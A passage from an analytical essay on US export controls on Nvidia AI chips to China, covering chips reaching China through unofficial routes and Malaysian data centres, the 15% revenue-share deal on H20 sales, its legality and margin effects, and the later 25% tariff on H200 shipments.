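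The reply is a stronger objection to four years of export controls than to the H20 decision. By April 2025 Beijing had already seen two rounds of restrictions, and sparing one chip probably wouldn't have restored its trust. Beijing's reluctance over the H200, a far better chip that Washington was offering, suggests that it would have limited the H20 too.

### Nvidia chips outside the official market

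Chinese companies also kept using Nvidia hardware that never appeared in its licensed China sales. Nanos and colleagues believe 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips reached China. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be about a million chips of the H100's generation, as many as the total number of 910Cs Huawei could have made from its TSMC dies.

Other companies rented computing power abroad, which was often legal. Emont, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *L’azzardo cinese di Jensen Huang*, describe a building site in Senawang, Malaysia, the size of about eighty football pitches. They present it as one of many sites in Southeast Asia at the centre of the dispute over Nvidia's China business. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies, and argues that the US government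 had largely chosen to permit this.

Even with these chips, China had less computing power than it would have had without the controls, but more than the controls' supporters intended. Chinese developers also kept writing for CUDA, so Nvidia's ecosystem lost less than Rasgon feared, and some demand that might have gone to Huawei went to Malaysia.

Washington is now trying to close that route. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences for data centres in Malaysia and four other countries. *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026) describes it as a restriction on renting American chips to Chinese companies. Nanos and colleagues report that banks have paused loans for related projects and that some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. They add that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and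 use them from abroad. The House of Representatives has passed a bill on remote access to AI chips, known as RASA. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, expect it or something similar to advance.

If the new rule works, Chinese companies will lose much of the foreign capacity that has let them delay moving to Ascend. That would be a stronger test of Bernstein's prediction than the three months without the H20. Beijing could still reduce the effect at any time by letting in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

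## Whether the government should take a share of China chip sales

In August 2025 the US government agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales. Nvidia had announced a month earlier that officials had assured it of licences, so the payment was a new condition on approval it already expected. The deal followed a meeting between Jensen Huang and President Trump, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD to pay US government 15% of revenue* (2025). Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025).

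Nvidia described the arrangement more cautiously. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (27 August 2025), Colette Kress said that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% of licensed H20 revenue but had not published a regulation requiring it. In a filing quoted by Fortune, the company warned that any such request could expose it to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay.

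The government's 15% share turned out to involve very little money. It would have been $300–750 million on the $2–5 billion of H20 sales that Kress thought possible in the following quarter. But according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2026, H20 sales under the August licences were about $60 million, so the share would have been $9 million. Nvidia doesn't mention paying it in its account of those licences.

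### The slippery-slope argument

Bernstein's analysts objected to the precedent. "It feels like a slippery slope to us," they wrote, according to a Reuters story carried by The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper. They asked whether the payments would be limited to Chinese AI or to products under export controls, and whether other companies would have to pay to sell in the region.

Reuters credits all of this to "Bernstein analysts". TipRanks' *New 15% Tariff Stuns Nvidia and AMD as Analysts Wonder Who's Next* attributes the phrase "slippery slope" to Rasgon, but links it to a different worry, that concessions could weaken Nvidia if China relied more on suppliers such as Huawei. Rasgon may well have written the questions about precedent, but it is safer to credit the team.

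The argument is that one payment makes the next easier to demand, even if the H20 payment itself does little harm. Once Nvidia has agreed to pay, officials have established that they can ask and only have to decide how much to ask for and from whom.

Extending the payments to uncontrolled products would be the biggest step, because the government can't withhold a licence that a product doesn't need. It would have to impose a control first. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, also quoted by Reuters, explained that if the government can charge for permission, it has an incentive to restrict products to collect the money. Bernstein's quoted remarks don't describe such a mechanism, and the slippery-slope argument is much weaker without one.

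Some officials wanted to go further. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the deal a model and a "beta test" and asking "why not expand it?" But the analysts Gordon interviewed saw it as a one-off that came out of trade talks with China. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, expected resistance from Congress, the press and the bureaucracy to discourage any further weakening of the controls.

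### The security and legal objections

Other critics thought the deal was wrong even if the government never repeated it. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argues that if the H20 is too dangerous to export, the government should keep blocking it, because a 15% payment does not reduce the danger. The United States has also asked the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to give up sales to China for the sake of security, and the paper adds that they may be less willing to do so if Washington will waive its own concerns for a fee. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, and John Moolenaar, its Republican chairman, also objected to the deal.

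Bernstein was poorly placed to make this objection because it thought the H20 restriction made no sense. In its view, the government was charging Nvidia to lift a restriction it should never have imposed.

The arrangement also faces a legal objection. The US Constitution forbids taxes and duties on exports, although it allows user fees, which are payments for a government service. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Associated Press that a 15% share of sales is plainly a tax, whatever the government calls it, and that he didn't expect the arrangement to last.

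Calling the payment a licence fee might avoid the constitutional ban, but the payment would then seem to violate a statutory one. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal law prohibits BIS from charging for considering or issuing an export licence.

Even so, a court might not have struck the arrangement down. The Congressional Research Service says only that the two provisions may be relevant, depending on the facts. For example, Nvidia arguably paid voluntarily, and TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so an H20 sent to China may not be an export from the United States. The companies with the clearest grounds to sue had also accepted the deal.

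### What a 15% payment does to margins

The Bernstein analysts estimated that the payment would cut gross margins on the affected chips by 5 to 15 percentage points, and the overall margins of Nvidia and AMD by about one point. The range for the affected chips is wide even though the rate is fixed at 15%, probably because the effect on the margin depends on how the company accounts for the payment.

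Suppose a chip sells for 100 and costs 30 to make. These are illustrative numbers, not Bernstein's.

| | No payment | Payment counted as a cost | Payment deducted from revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Cost | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Gross profit | 70 | 55 | 55 |
| Gross margin | 70% | 55% | about 65% |

The margin falls by 15 points in one case and by about 5 in the other, which matches the two ends of Bernstein's range. The company's gross profit on the chip is 55 in both cases, a fall of about 21%. That percentage is more useful to investors than the change in margin because it doesn't depend on the accounting.

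The company-wide estimate also holds up. China supplied 13% of Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2025. If all of those sales had been affected chips with a 70% margin, the 15% payment would have lowered Nvidia's overall margin by about 2 points when counted as a cost, or 0.6 points when deducted from revenue. AMD expected the controls to cost it $1.5 billion in sales a year, roughly 6% of its 2024 revenue. A 15% payment on those sales would lower AMD's margin by about 0.9 points when counted as a cost.

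The deal was easy for the companies to accept. Russ Mould, investment director at the British investment platform AJ Bell, told Reuters that China was so important to both companies that giving up some of the money looked logical on paper. In the example, the company would make a gross profit of 55 instead of nothing. For the H20s that Nvidia had already written off, the gain would be close to the full 85.

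This is a good reason for Nvidia to pay, but it does little to show whether the government should ask, since Nvidia faced having no sales only because the government had blocked them. It also doesn't answer Bernstein's objection, and may strengthen it. If 85% of a sale is better than none, so is 75%, and officials can expect a company to accept the higher charge too.

### The administration's defence

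Trump defended the deal by calling the H20 "obsolete" and saying China already had an equivalent. An unnamed US official told Reuters that selling the chip did not compromise national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to keep Chinese developers on American technology, and he also said the resumption of sales was part of negotiations over Chinese rare earths. Bessent said he didn't want Huawei to spread its technology abroad and make Chinese technology the global standard.

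Most of these are reasons to allow the sales, and Bernstein had made similar arguments, but they don't explain why Nvidia should pay the government. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, the charge works slightly against that aim, because Nvidia might pass the cost on to them.

Trump justified the payment by saying he wanted the money "for the country". A licence can be worth billions of dollars to Nvidia, and the government could reasonably want the public to receive part of that. But this is an argument about revenue, and it applies to any valuable export the government can block. Applying it consistently would lead to the expansion that worried Bernstein.

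### The 25% charge on the H200

The government asked for a larger share within four months. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to China and that the United States would collect 25% of the sales (Profit, *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, 2025). Carroll wrote in *Trump's Nvidia move could help China win the AI war, analysts say* (2025) that the administration had found a way to put a price on America's AI edge.

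This time the charge was a tariff, which has a clearer legal basis and is much easier to defend than an expectation that officials never wrote into a regulation. The H200 licence that Nvidia received in February 2026 required the chips to be inspected in the United States before going to the customer. The chips come from Taiwan, so they enter the country as imports, and Nvidia told investors that each one would be subject to a 25% tariff. The Constitution's ban on export taxes doesn't cover import tariffs. A critic could still call it an export tax in disguise, because Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes collecting the tariff as the purpose of the detour.

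If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the chip in the example would leave Nvidia with a profit of 45 instead of 70. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) suggests that the shortage of AI chips could let Nvidia raise its prices enough to offset the tariff. To keep its profit at 70, Nvidia would have to raise the price from 100 to about 133, and its Chinese customers would then be paying the tariff. Kress said in August 2026 that H200s for China earned less than the company's average margin, which suggests that Nvidia absorbed at least part of the tariff, although the H200 is an older chip and might have had a lower margin anyway.

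The government collected little at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). A 25% tariff on all $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would be $600 million, more than sixty times the government's possible share of the H20 sales. But Nvidia has since stopped the shipments, and the tariff income is likely to disappear with them, according to 黃 (2026) in *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國*.

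Part of Bernstein's warning has therefore come true. The government repeated the demand, at a higher rate and for a better chip, and found a legal form it could use again. The tariff also doesn't appear to be written for Nvidia alone, since a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne in November 2026 describes it as applying to "eligible chips" imported for shipment to China. But the payments don't appear to have spread so far beyond Chinese AI or beyond controlled products, which were two of Bernstein's three questions. TipRanks speculated in August 2025 that Intel, Qualcomm or Broadcom might be next, but there is no clear sign that any of them has had to give up a share of its China sales.

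It is harder to tell whether the money has influenced security decisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, cites a report in The Information that Kessler pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections. One would expect this if revenue were outweighing security, but the administration had another motive. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

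The prospect of payment hasn't led the government to grant everything Nvidia wanted, either. When Trump confirmed the H20 deal, he said he might also allow a weakened version of Blackwell, the generation after the H200's. 黃 reports that Huang pressed for Blackwell sales to China but the administration never approved them. The government also went ahead with its November 2026 rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers. Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies thinks the rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion of data-centre revenue next year. The rule is only weak evidence that revenue doesn't sway the government, though, because the government would not have collected its 25% on chips shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia.
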